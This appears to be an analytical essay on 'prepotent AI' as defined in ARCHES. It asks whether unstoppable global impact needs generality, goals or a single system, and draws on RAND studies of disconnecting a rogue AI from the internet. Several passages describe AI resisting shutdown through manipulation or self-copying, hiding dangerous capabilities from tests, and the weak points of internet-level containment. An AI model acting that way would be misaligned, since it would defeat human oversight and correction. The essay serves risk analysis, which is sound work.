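# Prepotent AI without general intelligence or a single agent

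## What "prepotent AI" means

Prepotent AI is hypothetical AI whose deployment would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, in a way that people could neither stop nor reverse. Andrew Critch and David Krueger defined the term in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which compiles research directions that might lower the risk of human extinction from AI. They needed a name for the sort of AI that could pose this risk, and they wanted to classify it by its effect on the world rather than by its mental abilities, which are the basis of terms such as "human-level AI", "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence".

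The worry is much older than the term "prepotent AI". In 1951 Alan Turing suggested that thinking machines would at some stage take control. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned about machines that act so fast and irrevocably that nobody has the data to intervene before the action is complete. ARCHES adds thresholds for how large and how irrevocable the effect must be, which neither man specified.

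### The two criteria

ARCHES calls an AI system or technology prepotent if deploying it would transform humanity's habitat in a way that is "at least as impactful as humanity" and "unstoppable to humanity".

The first half of the definition is the impact criterion. The effects must be at least as significant as everything humanity has done to the Earth so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions. A technology that eliminated a few professions or decided a war would fall far short of this. The criterion covers both good and bad changes.

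The second half is the unstoppability criterion, which requires that no group of humans alive at the time could stop or reverse the transformation, even if every one of them agreed to try. Prepotence therefore depends on the people as well as the technology, and a system can become prepotent without changing if people become less able to control it. Critch and Krueger describe a case in which people fight among themselves after a system's release and destroy the resources or coordination that had kept it in check.

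Critch and Krueger add that altering the transformation does not count as stopping it. Suppose that automated industry were spreading over the planet, and that people could get it to build on deserts and spare farmland but could not make it stop building. They would have some influence over their future, possibly enough to survive, but the industry would still be prepotent. A large enough alteration starts to look like a stop, however, and ARCHES gives no rule for distinguishing the two.

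Critch sometimes uses looser wording. His web page for Critch and Krueger's ARCHES describes prepotent AI as "impossible or very difficult" to turn off through coordinated human effort. "Very difficult" would include much that the formal definition excludes, such as technologies that people could abandon, but only with terrible consequences, so the formal definition is the better test for candidates.

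### What counts as a system

Critch and Krueger use "AI system" to mean any collection of one or more automated decision-making units. Neither the units nor the people who made them need to cooperate or compete. The definition covers anything an engineer might call a decision-making tool, an agent, a multi-agent system or a society of machines, as well as things that fit none of those labels.

In a 2020 podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch explained why he used both "system" and "technology". One can count systems, but a technology is more like butter, in that it spreads and there can be more or less of it. A laboratory may correctly conclude that the one system it has built threatens nobody. Then other people copy and modify it, and soon the technology is everywhere, in uses the laboratory never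 examined. Critch also thinks one can treat all the AI of a given kind as a single system, so that all the self-driving cars in the world form one big system with many builders.

The definition is wide enough to count any collection as a system, so a prepotent "system" may by definition consist of many machines with many owners. This does not show that such a collection could have effects as large as prepotence requires.

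### Neighbouring categories

Transformative AI is the broadest of the related categories. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it for the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. A system could qualify by doing all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that causes such a transition, or by doing the jobs that made up most of the world's full-time employment in 2016 at a similar cost. It could also be such a technology itself, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons could be. Karnofsky kept the term broad to include AI that outperforms humans in only a few domains, but he did not mean it to cover "transforming" an industry in the everyday sense. *What Open Philanthropy Means by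 “Transformative AI”*, a later note from the same funder, now called Coefficient Giving, stresses how extreme a change the term implies.

Critch and Krueger treat prepotent AI as transformative AI that is also unstoppable once deployed. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch illustrates the difference with an AI that sells solar panels from door to door. It covers every roof, ends the need for fossil fuels and upsets relations between states that used to depend on one another for energy. This AI is transformative but not prepotent, because it would stop if everybody agreed not to answer the door. As Critch and Krueger note, Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI only roughly matches the impact criterion, because matching one historical revolution is a lower bar than matching all that humanity has done. Prepotent AI is still a subset of transformative AI, since any AI that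 meets the higher bar also meets the lower one.

Some writers use "transformative" in a way that rules out stoppable cases. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish three levels. Narrowly transformative AI changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. Transformative AI changes most of life, as electricity did, and radically transformative AI brings change on the scale of the industrial revolution. All three levels involve "practically irreversible change", which they define as change that no motivated group could reverse with the will, knowledge and resources it has. "Radically transformative" therefore means nearly the same as "prepotent". The difference is that Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's definition concerns whether people could undo a change that has already happened, while the one in ARCHES also covers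 whether they could halt it midway.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also fairly criticize the older definitions because nobody had explained what "comparable to the industrial revolution" would look like. They suggest watching measures such as economic output and war-making capacity, both of which began to rise sharply in the industrial period. ARCHES names no measure. This hardly matters for an AI that remade the whole planet, but borderline cases will require judgement.

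Unsurvivable AI, the smallest category, is AI whose deployment would create conditions in which the human species cannot live. Critch and Krueger call it "misaligned prepotent AI", or MPAI, and they reason that any unsurvivable AI must be prepotent, since people who could stop it would not be doomed. Critch later said in an interview that he preferred "unsurvivable", because "misaligned" involves a value judgement about where misalignment begins. Survivable prepotent AI is logically possible. Critch imagines one that builds infrastructure around the world and permanently looks after everybody's health and education, whether or not anybody likes being unable to switch it off. ARCHES also mentions, but sets aside, "extinctive" AI, which leads to human extinction even though people could have prevented it at every step.

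Critch and Krueger expect survivable cases to be rare, for a reason they call the human fragility argument. People need water, food, breathable air, and a narrow range of temperatures and air pressures, so most possible states of the Earth would kill them, while machines can work on the sea floor or on Mars. A technology that transforms the planet and can't be stopped will therefore probably make it deadly to people, unless its makers have taken great care to prevent that.

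Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by ability, so it does not fit into these nested categories. A working definition is a single AI system at or above skilled human level across most cognitive tasks. Definitions vary, which is partly why people dispute whether AGI has already arrived. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, set the standard at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divide it into ten equally weighted cognitive abilities, including reasoning, working memory and vision. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) treats generality as a matter of degree, with levels that range from competence in several different domains to competence in most, and then all, human cognitive domains. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that other researchers care about how efficiently a system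 learns new skills, so the same system can be AGI by one definition and not by another. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) denies that human cognition, the usual model for AGI, is general in any meaningful way.

All of these definitions of AGI concern the abilities of a mind, so the choice among them matters little for the comparison with prepotence. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not directly predict automation or economic effects, and they leave out physical skills. One machine with the abilities of a well-educated adult, running on a computer that its owner can unplug, would be AGI by their standard but would not transform the world. A hundred million copies might, but much of the effect would come from their number and how people used them. By these definitions, an AI can be both AGI and prepotent, or either one without the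 other.

Superintelligence is the same kind of ability as general intelligence, but at a higher level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in 1998 as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. He has since argued that such an intellect would probably be unstoppable. If he is right, most or all superintelligent AI would be prepotent, though the definition doesn't require it. Critch and Krueger observe that Bostrom's arguments seem to assume an AI that behaves more or less like a rational agent, an assumption they would rather avoid.

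Critch's summary of ARCHES calls prepotence a property "weaker than" human-level AI, AGI or superintelligence. Critch presumably means that prepotence requires less ability, but it also requires much greater effects. Prepotence is not weaker in the logical sense, where having the stronger property guarantees having the weaker one, because the example of the unplugged machine shows that an AGI need not be prepotent.

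### Deployment events

The word "deployment" suggests a launch day, and Critch and Krueger deliberately stretch it. A prepotent AI deployment event happens either when a prepotent technology goes into use or when a technology already in use becomes prepotent. They count the second case because humanity's loss of control from that moment on may be much the same. They define transformative and unsurvivable deployment events in the same two-sided way. If all three kinds of event occur, their dates must satisfy

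$$T_{\text{trans}} \le T_{\text{prep}} \le T_{\text{MPAI}}$$

The categories come in this order because they are nested. Every prepotent technology is also transformative, so the first prepotent technology cannot be in use before the first transformative one. The same reasoning puts unsurvivable AI last.

After $T_{\text{trans}}$, a global transformation is on its way, though people may still be able to stop or undo it. After $T_{\text{prep}}$, they can't stop or undo it, but they may be able to steer it. After $T_{\text{MPAI}}$, they can no longer prevent their own extinction, which may still be years away. The dates coincide if somebody releases a system that is unsurvivable from its first day. They differ if a system changes the world while people can still withdraw it, and they later lose that ability.

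ARCHES gives an example of how this might happen. Group A runs a powerful AI system that manages the development of other machine-learning systems. It is not prepotent, because it lacks one important cognitive ability, which the paper does not specify. Group B publishes an open-source algorithm, and Group A's system learns of it, uses it to acquire the missing ability, and becomes prepotent. Neither group released a prepotent system, so an inspection on the day of release might miss the danger. Developers may also lack information about what their system has been doing since its release, ignore that information, or study it closely and still fail to see where it leads. Critch and Krueger therefore want a rigorous theory for recognising when a system is or might become prepotent, even if its behaviour hides its full capabilities.

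In June 2020 Critch and Krueger wrote that the AI then in use posed no existential risk because its capabilities and scope of application were too limited. Both change, so their judgement would need to be reassessed for later systems.

### Three separate claims

The ARCHES definition does not require general intelligence, goals or a single machine. The most familiar picture of dangerous AI, a lone superintelligence with its own plans, combines all three. They can occur separately, even in ordinary software, so an argument against one is not an argument against the others. A chess program chooses moves to achieve a goal but can only play chess. A language model that only answers questions can cover any subject without much agency, in the sense of planning and acting to bring something about. Rival banks' trading programs affect one another all day, though nobody designed them as one system.

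So there are three claims to examine: that prepotence does not require generality, that it does not require agency, and that it does not require a single system. Evidence for one may not support the others. If a narrow weapons system with a fixed objective met both criteria, it would show that prepotence does not require generality, but not whether it requires agency.

Each claim can also be read in two ways. The first is as a claim about the definition, which is easy to confirm by reading it, though something the definition leaves out may still be necessary in practice. The second is harder to establish because it is causal: AI that is narrow, has no goals, or is spread among many owners could in fact transform the Earth and withstand every human effort to stop it. Critch and Krueger are cautious about this second reading. They call it "conceivable" that AI could lead to human extinction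 without ever reaching human-level intelligence or fully general reasoning, and they support this by describing particular capabilities that might be enough.

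## Whether global, unstoppable impact requires general intelligence

Critch and Krueger's case that prepotent AI need not be generally intelligent comes down to three premises:

1. Prepotence depends on what a technology does to the world, whatever goes on inside it.
2. What a technology does to the world depends on particular capabilities, such as copying itself quickly or persuading people.
3. Some set of capabilities that would be enough for prepotence falls short of general intelligence.

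If all three premises are true, an AI could be prepotent without being AGI. The first follows from the definition. The second is hard to deny, because even a brilliant general reasoner affects the world only when it designs, builds or persuades. Nearly all the disagreement is therefore about the third.

Premise 3 could be true merely because of how AGI is defined. Hendrycks and colleagues reserve the term for a score of 100% across ten abilities, one of which is hearing. A deaf machine that surpassed every living scientist and military commander would score at most 90%, so it would not count as AGI, but few people would find that reassuring. The premise only matters if the abilities sufficient for global, unstoppable impact leave out much of what people mean by general intelligence.

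### Three capabilities that might be enough

Critch and Krueger prefer to start from "minimum viable existential risks". They name three classes of capability that might make an AI prepotent: technological autonomy, replication speed and social acumen.

Technological autonomy is the ability to outperform the combined efforts of the world's top scientists, engineers and industry professionals at new, independent research and engineering. An AI with this ability might build other systems that are prepotent. It might also expand its own activities in the physical world until people could no longer contend with it, as other animals cannot contend with human industry. The ability is broad, because research on this scale requires learning unfamiliar subjects, planning over long periods and noticing when a result is wrong. It also far exceeds what one well-educated adult can do. Most people would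 call a technologically autonomous AI general, even if it lacked tact or a sense of humour.

Replication speed is the ability to self-replicate and consume the Earth's physical resources too quickly for civilisation to intervene. This seems to need the least generality, since bacteria multiply without any intelligence at all. What matters is the doubling time. If a replicator starts with mass $m$ and doubles every $\tau$, it reaches mass $M$ after

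$$t = \tau \log_2 \frac{M}{m}$$

Growth by a factor of a trillion takes about forty doublings. A machine that doubled every day would go from one kilogram to a billion tonnes in six weeks, while one that doubled every year would take forty years, giving people decades to respond.

Software can copy itself much faster than a machine can, but it runs on computers that people own and supply with electricity. A machine's doubling time includes the time needed for every step in making another machine, such as mining, refining, generating power and making chips. A physical replicator would therefore need either a design that already covered the whole chain of production or the ability to solve engineering problems as they came up. The second is technological autonomy again. With the first, the replicator could be quite narrow, because its designers would have supplied the intelligence in advance.

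Social acumen is the ability to manipulate nations into giving up control of their resources, suddenly or gradually. Critch and Krueger illustrate it with the Holocaust, which they attribute in large part to one man's highly influential use of language at a time of geopolitical unrest. The example shows that words can set off a catastrophe, but it is poor evidence that a narrow system could do the same, because the speaker had ordinary human intelligence and a whole state carried out his wishes. An AI that manipulated nations would need to understand their institutions, their rivalries and what their citizens believe, which is already broad knowledge. It would also have to keep what it had gained. To count as unstoppable, it would have to withstand everybody suddenly agreeing to stop it. Persuasion would already have failed in that case, so the system would need some other source of power.

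*The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, a commentary on ARCHES, correctly says that none of the three capabilities requires superintelligence in principle. This claim is weaker than premise 3, because an AI could fall well short of superintelligence and still be AGI.

### The virus and its host

Critch and Krueger defend the replication case by analogy with a virus, which takes apart an organism's cells for material to copy itself and may kill the organism as a side effect. The virus is not more intelligent than its host in any natural sense. It only has to overwhelm or evade the immune system, a task they call "a domain-specific problem".

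This analogy shows that an attacker can destroy something without being cleverer than it, so humanity's wide range of abilities doesn't prove that an AI would need an equally wide range to defeat humanity. But the analogy supports premise 3 only if humanity also has something like an immune system, a single defence whose defeat would leave nothing else to stop an attacker.

The comparison is loose in other respects. A virus copies itself using machinery already present in the cells it invades. The nearest equivalent for an AI would be the world's computers and factories, which people can switch off. A virus can also kill one organism without killing the species, because some individuals resist it and others are never exposed to it. Since prepotence must hold against all of humanity, a closer match would be a disease that no population could stop from spreading. Viruses also evolved to fit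 their hosts over many generations, whereas the developers of a narrow AI would have no other civilisations to train it on.

### Defences that people can change

The hardest objection to premise 3 is that people can change their defences on purpose. Immune systems also adapt, by producing new antibodies, but people can use completely different kinds of defence, such as closing borders or funding vaccines. If an AI got past one defence, people could cut off its electricity, block its payments, bomb its factories or redesign whatever it was exploiting. A system that could withstand all of this might need to be competent in as many fields as its opponents, which is close to what generality means.

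The definition of prepotence strengthens the objection. A system is unstoppable only if no human response would work, so people need to find just one that does. A single gap in the system's abilities can be enough to allow this, as in Critch and Krueger's own example of an AI that is not prepotent because it lacks one cognitive ability.

A formula from a different setting makes the issue more precise. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, score how well a system suits a task as

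$$S = \Big(\sum_k w_k\,\theta_k^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}$$

Here $\theta_k$ is the system's level on capability $k$, and $w_k$ is how much that capability matters for the task, with weights that add up to one. The number $p$ controls how much strengths make up for weaknesses. At $p=1$ the formula gives a weighted average. As $p$ falls, weaknesses count for more, until the score depends only on the lowest capability with nonzero weight.

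Suppose a system has a level of 100 on one capability and 1 on nine others, all equally important. Its average ($p=1$) is 10.9, its geometric mean ($p=0$) is about 1.6, and its minimum ($p\to-\infty$) is 1, so how capable it seems overall depends on $p$. Prunty and colleagues use $p=0$ as a natural midpoint for workplace tasks, but nobody has measured the right value for a contest with civilisation. An opponent who can choose where to attack will attack the weakest point, which pushes $p$ down. In the virus's contest with its host, however, nearly all the weight falls on one capability, so the virus's other weaknesses hardly matter.

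People do not always adapt in time. Critch and Krueger give historical examples on both sides of a related question, whether people would coordinate their use of powerful AI. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 banned the production of CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. But in the First World War, military tactics lagged behind weapons such as the machine gun, and casualties were unprecedented.

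A defender of premise 3 can reply that a fast enough system would leave no time for new defences. Exponential growth is also easy to underestimate, because ten doublings before the end, a replicator has reached only about a thousandth of its final size. But prepotence requires changing the planet at least as much as humanity has, and that takes energy and machinery however fast the software runs. The relevant speed is that of the physical process, and a narrow system would have to keep that process going when it ran into problems outside its speciality.

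Surprise might also help, since people can't prepare for an attack that nobody has imagined, but this advantage shrinks as they study the attack. The definition also removes part of the advantage, because people who have unanimously agreed to stop a transformation must know that it is happening. They may still not know how to stop it. It is unclear whether people "have the ability" to do something when they have the tools but haven't worked out how, and a system that relied on their ignorance would be safe from them only until somebody found a way to stop it.

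The last reply is that some defences are slow to change whatever people decide. Nobody can rebuild the world's food supply in a month, and people will need oxygen for the foreseeable future. This reply holds up better under the unanimity clause, which removes political delays but not delays due to construction or biology. It fails where people can stop the cause of the harm instead. For example, governments could not repair the ozone layer directly, but they could stop factories from making CFCs.

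A narrow system could therefore win if it was fast and unexpected, attacked something that people couldn't change quickly, and kept its own source out of their reach. It could also get its breadth from human helpers or from other specialised systems that together form a "patchwork AGI". Such combinations seem possible but demanding, so the objection makes narrow prepotence look like a special case without refuting premise 3.

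### Possible, likely, and likely before AGI

The claim that prepotence does not entail AGI means only that a prepotent AI without general intelligence is logically possible. One coherent scenario is enough to show this, and the fast replicator is one.

Physical possibility also requires that the laws of nature allow someone to build such a system. Critch and Krueger think prepotent AI is "probably" physically possible, because they see no reason why humans, a product of evolution, should be unsurpassable at controlling their environment. This argument applies to prepotent AI in general, including the superintelligent kind. For the narrow kind, they offer only the virus and the list of capabilities, which make physical possibility plausible but don't demonstrate it.

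Neither sort of possibility makes narrow prepotent AI likely. Somebody would have to build it, either by accident or with the means and a motive, and the demanding combination of circumstances would also have to occur. Critch and Krueger state that they are not predicting the scenarios they describe.

The claim that narrow prepotent AI is likely *before* AGI needs evidence about how AI capabilities develop, because the argument from the three premises has no bearing on which comes first. Even if both were bound to arrive eventually, developers might reach general intelligence first, and from then on the most dangerous systems might all be general. The order also depends on how AGI is defined, since a less demanding definition would be met sooner.

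### Whether strong capabilities arrive together

If an AI that is very good at one thing is usually good at everything, a system strong enough to be prepotent will probably also be general. Results on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI models, give this view considerable support. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was nearly as high for benchmarks in different categories (0.68) as for those in the same category (0.79).

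Studies that look for a common factor behind the scores reach similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance in the scores of 156 language models on ten benchmarks. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analyzed 96 model configurations from a July 2026 leaderboard that had scores on all twelve benchmarks. The best single weighted combination of scores captured 79.4% of the variance. Four of the benchmarks imitated paid professional work or multi-step tasks with software tools, but even these did not form a separate factor by the rule Zhu set beforehand.

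Part of this agreement may come from differences in release date. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations. When Zhu adjusted for release date, the main factor's share of the benchmarks' common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The sample was too small to confirm a real fall, as the 95% interval for the change ran from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. The tests may also overlap, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* itself treats the single factor as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing.

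One study suggests that the common factor has weakened. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that it explained 92% of the variance on four benchmarks among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among models from after September 2024, when models trained for step-by-step reasoning arrived. The later group contained four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few to confirm a change. Zhu's sample is much larger and more recent, so his high figure is a reason to doubt that the factor has kept declining, although the two studies used different benchmarks.

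The reason benchmark scores rise together matters more for premise 3 than how closely they track each other. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all tasks, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, and developers work on each of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look about the same in both. AlphaGo, a program that was superhuman at Go and useless for anything else, fits the contingent world. A pattern that Epoch AI found among recent models also fits it, though less strongly. Anthropic's Claude models did better on multi-step computer tasks than their general level would predict, and worse on vision and advanced mathematics. A developer with unusual aims, such as an army, could push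 one ability far beyond the rest in a contingent world, but would find this much harder in a deep one.

Abilities that improve in step can still pass human level at very different times. Suppose that a model's score on ability $k$ is $a_k + b_k g$, where $g$ is its general capability, and that the human level is $h_k$. The model reaches that level when

$$g = \frac{h_k - a_k}{b_k}$$

Even if all the scores are perfectly correlated, models that start far behind humans on one ability and close to them on another will reach human level on the second well before the first. High correlations are therefore no evidence that models reach human level on every ability at once.

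Actual models have uneven capability profiles. Prunty and colleagues estimated eight groups of capabilities for six models from Google and OpenAI. All six were strongest on factual knowledge, language and social cognition, and weakest on planning and on reasoning about actions and objects. Scores varied much more between capabilities than between models. On a logarithmic scale, the average was 5.59 for factual knowledge and 0.29 for object permanence, the ability to track things that are out of sight. Each capability has its own scale of difficulty, so these two averages are only roughly comparable.

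In 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues likewise found that GPT-5, which scored 57% overall, had a "jagged" profile of abilities, with a critical weakness in long-term memory storage. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticizes them for averaging scores across the ten abilities, since an average can hide a missing one. Physical work is another weakness. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which found that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks.

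If this pattern holds, social acumen is the one of Critch and Krueger's three capabilities most likely to develop ahead of general intelligence, because it draws on language and an understanding of people. However, manipulating a nation would take far more ability than scoring well on test questions about social situations. Physical replication and technological autonomy depend on planning and handling objects, where the models in these studies were weak.

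It is uncertain how long the gaps will last. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) attributes them to brain functions, such as cognitive flexibility and lifelong learning, that shape behaviour but are hard to infer from it, so ordinary training data contain little information about them. If so, more data of the same kind will not close the gaps, and powerful but uneven systems could be in use for years before AGI. This explanation remains a hypothesis because the large neuroscience datasets that might instil these functions do not yet exist. Planning, however, has improved quickly. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest model that Prunty and colleagues examined, scored 4.25 on it, while the next best scored 2.37. If other weaknesses disappear as fast, there may be only a short period in which an AI could be prepotent but still narrow.

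## What makes a system unstoppable if it has no goals of its own

The usual explanation of why people might be unable to stop an advanced AI is that the AI would prevent them. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom developed the best-known version of this argument, which starts from the fact that some things help with almost any goal. A system that proves theorems and one that manages warehouses would both do better with more computing power, and neither can work once switched off. A system that planned well enough would therefore tend to avoid shutdown, even if nobody had given it the goal of surviving. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence, because agents with very different final goals would converge on the same intermediate ones.

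Critch and Krueger take seriously the risk that an AI agent will resist being shut down. They compare such an AI to an employee crafty enough to block every attempt to fire him, through legal technicalities or manipulation. One remedy they discuss is to leave the AI uncertain about its goal, so that it treats an attempt to switch it off as evidence that shutdown serves the goal. This can fail if the designers specify the uncertainty badly, and too much uncertainty makes the AI worse at its work.

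In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) accept that continuing to run may help a system complete its task, depending on its objective and constraints, but they deny that every capable AI must resist intervention.

Instrumental convergence also gives an agent only a motive to stay on. The agent still needs a means, such as copying itself to other computers or becoming indispensable. A system could also gain those means without any motive, through its design, commercial pressure or accident. But a system without goals would be at a disadvantage, because it wouldn't look for a new means when people defeated the old one.

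Critch and Krueger prefer not to assume that an AI system is an agent, so they describe control as people's ability to retain or regain control of a situation involving the system, even when they can't understand it or instruct it in the normal way. People could lose this ability even if the system has no goals, for at least four reasons. The system might act faster than they can respond, or be spread across too many owners and places. They might depend on it so heavily that shutting it down would ruin them. Its physical effects might also continue after it was turned off.

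### What the unanimity clause rules out

Under the unanimity clause, everybody is assumed to have agreed to stop the transformation, which removes many of the obstacles to a real shutdown. No owner refuses, no government holds out for an advantage, and no company keeps its systems running because its rivals do. Critch and Krueger compare uncoordinated AI development to carbon emissions, which countries keep producing because of their own economic incentives. Such incentives don't matter once everybody is assumed to agree. A tool that people could switch off if they all agreed to is therefore not prepotent, even if in practice they would never agree.

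People may be unable to stop a dangerous process even if everyone agrees to stop it. Sienicki and Sienicki list six factors that affect whether people can intervene. People need to locate the process, observe what it is doing, have the authority to act, and be able to isolate or interrupt its parts. It also matters how much they depend on the process and whether they have an independent fallback. Universal agreement provides the authority but does not change the other five factors.

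The unanimity clause also excludes some disasters as bad as any it covers. Critch and Krueger place "extinctive" AI, where people could save themselves at every point but never do, between prepotent AI and unsurvivable AI. This category is possible because people can sometimes survive a transformation they cannot stop. Suppose that automated industry is making the open air unbreathable and nobody can halt it, but there is time and material to build sealed cities. People argue over the cost until everyone has died. The industry was prepotent, since no agreement could have stopped it, but it was not unsurvivable, since an agreement to build the cities would have saved them.

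Critch and Krueger's description of extinctive AI also fits systems that people could have stopped. If a tool poisoned the world's water and everybody kept using it because it was profitable, humanity could die out even though it was able to prevent this. The tool would be extinctive in the ordinary sense of the word, but it would not be prepotent, and Critch and Krueger treat extinctive AI as a kind of prepotent AI. An AI that is not prepotent may therefore still be unsafe.

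### Acting faster than people can respond

Norbert Wiener's 1960 essay, which ARCHES quotes, describes a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. It may bankrupt its owner by filling his warehouses with bottles he can't sell before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Nothing prevents him from stopping the factory during those six months, but he finds out too late that he should. Wiener thought such problems arise whenever two operators work on very different time scales, whichever is faster.

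Sienicki and Sienicki describe intervention as a sequence in which people detect a problem, understand it, decide what to do and then act. If these steps follow one another, the time people need to respond is

$$R = t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}}$$

The unanimity clause assumes that people already agree, so it leaves out the time they would need to decide. It arguably leaves out the time needed for detection too, since people have to be aware of the transformation before they can agree to stop it. They still have to find out what is causing it and then interrupt it.

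Finding the cause can be difficult. RAND's *Infinite Potential* (2025) describes an exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to identify the source of the attack before shaping an international response. Agreement between governments would make it easier to share evidence, but officials would still have to work out which machines to disconnect. Automatic safeguards can help because they can act before anyone has found the cause, just as a circuit breaker cuts the current before anyone knows what caused the fault.

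A system that outpaces this response is not necessarily prepotent. Let $E(t)$ be the irreversible change it has caused by time $t$ after its launch, and let $E^*$ be the amount of change that meets the impact criterion. If everybody agreed on the first day that it should stop, speed alone would make it prepotent only if

$$E(t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{act}}) \ge E^*$$

Software can do harm faster than people can understand it and still be stoppable. In 2012 faulty software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, ran up huge losses before the staff could work out what was wrong, but they did stop it, and the harm was tiny compared with $E^*$. A change as large as $E^*$ can't happen faster than the machinery needed to carry it out allows, so people would probably have time for some response.

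Speed is more likely to matter by helping a system spread before anyone reacts. Critch and Krueger warn that a simple power-down procedure, which works well on ordinary AI, could fail against a powerful system that had already built and started copies of itself. People would then have to shut down many machines in many places.

### Dispersal, and the example of the internet

Critch and Krueger observe that owners can safely shut down nearly all machines today, but that some machines, such as the internet, have no owner. They call the internet "not so easy to shut down by legitimate means". It is a good test of whether dispersal can make a technology unstoppable, even though it is not an AI, because it is spread across the world and has no single off switch.

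*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines whether the United States could, alone and at short notice, contain a dangerous AI that had spread around the world. It considers three ways to disconnect it.

One way to shut down the internet is to disrupt routing. The internet consists of about 200,000 networks, each run by one organisation. Each network announces to its neighbours which addresses it can reach. A small group of backbone companies, called Tier 1 providers, connects the rest. If all of these providers withdrew their announcements at once, nearly the entire internet would become unreachable. Making all of it unreachable would probably require the other networks to withdraw theirs too.

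Another method is to attack the domain name system, which translates the names of websites into numerical addresses. It relies on 13 root servers with nearly 2,000 copies around the world. Twelve organisations run them, and nine of these have their headquarters in the United States. Most lookups would still work for about a day after a shutdown, because other computers store recent answers. Even after that, software that already had the numerical addresses could still use them.

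Cutting the physical connections would be even harder. By one count, the internet has more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks pass traffic to one another, and over 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links. Vermeer judges that nobody could disconnect all of these in time to help. But disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and important groups of cables would probably still disrupt a significant majority of traffic.

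Vermeer concludes that none of these methods is likely to be reliable. But his question differs from the one raised by the unanimity clause, and much of his pessimism depends on that difference. He doubts that the United States could gain control of foreign providers, whereas under the clause they would all cooperate, as would the smaller networks. He also expects a capable rogue AI to find new routes through systems it controlled, as an agent would. The internet's automatic defences might still protect a collection of programs without goals, since Vermeer notes that monitoring systems would probably detect such a large disruption and reverse or filter it. But the people who run those defences could turn them off.

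Dispersal therefore does not make the internet unstoppable. It has an enormous number of switches instead of one, but people can reach them. They would need to prepare carefully, because they could not use the internet to organise afterwards. Vermeer stresses that disconnection would only contain a rogue AI, and that people would still have to remove it from each machine.

This result agrees with Sienicki and Sienicki, who hold that distribution does not make a network "inherently uncontrollable". They argue that people can keep control through boundaries that isolate parts from each other, coordinated authority, monitoring and shutdown procedures. But people must judge these measures against the whole process, including whatever continues after they have disabled individual parts. The analysis is conceptual, and they did not test it on a real network.

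A dispersed system could still defeat a united humanity if people could not find its parts, or if new copies appeared faster than people removed the old ones. Incomplete removal might even make the remaining copies harder to find, since the ones people overlooked would be the ones that spread. A population of programs might in this way become evasive without any of them planning it. Critch and Krueger make a similar point about testing, where a selection process could favour systems that obscure their dangerous capabilities, even if those systems have no intention of doing so.

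Against machines that nobody can find, Vermeer considers the much cruder option of nuclear explosions in space, which would produce electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics on the ground. He estimates that one explosion would expose about 100,000 square kilometres to a strong pulse, so covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take about 150. The unanimity clause removes one of his main objections, that other nuclear powers would mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate. However, it would still be uncertain how much the pulses would damage equipment inside buildings, and they would still harm the power supplies that people need.

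If everyone agreed to it, switching off every computer they own would be a less destructive way to reach hidden copies of the system. If people could do that, dispersal would make the system extremely expensive to shut down, but not unstoppable.

### Dependence that makes shutdown ruinous

Switching off an AI may be dangerous even when it is easy. Critch and Krueger point out that somebody has to take over a car or an aircraft when its control system stops, so shutting the system down safely means handing control to people or to another system. They see the same problem in "too big to fail" companies, which governments can't replace when the companies begin to malfunction. In one of their examples, many people might suffer or die because an AI managing a city's electrical grid obeys a single person's order to shut down.

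The internet presents this difficulty on a global scale. Vermeer lists industrial control systems, finance, public safety, traffic control and military operations among the functions that rely on it. Shutting it down without preparation would cause massive economic harm and could seriously harm people's wellbeing. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the general pattern, in which an organisation may keep legal authority over a system and physical access to it but find it increasingly difficult to intervene because it lacks a workable alternative. This can happen gradually, as people hand over one task after another.

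These are strong reasons to expect that people would not switch such a system off, but weaker reasons to call it unstoppable. People who have agreed that the transformation should stop have accepted the harm of stopping it, however terrible. If they can carry out that decision, the system is not prepotent. A united humanity could also spend ten years building substitutes and retraining workers before it withdrew the system.

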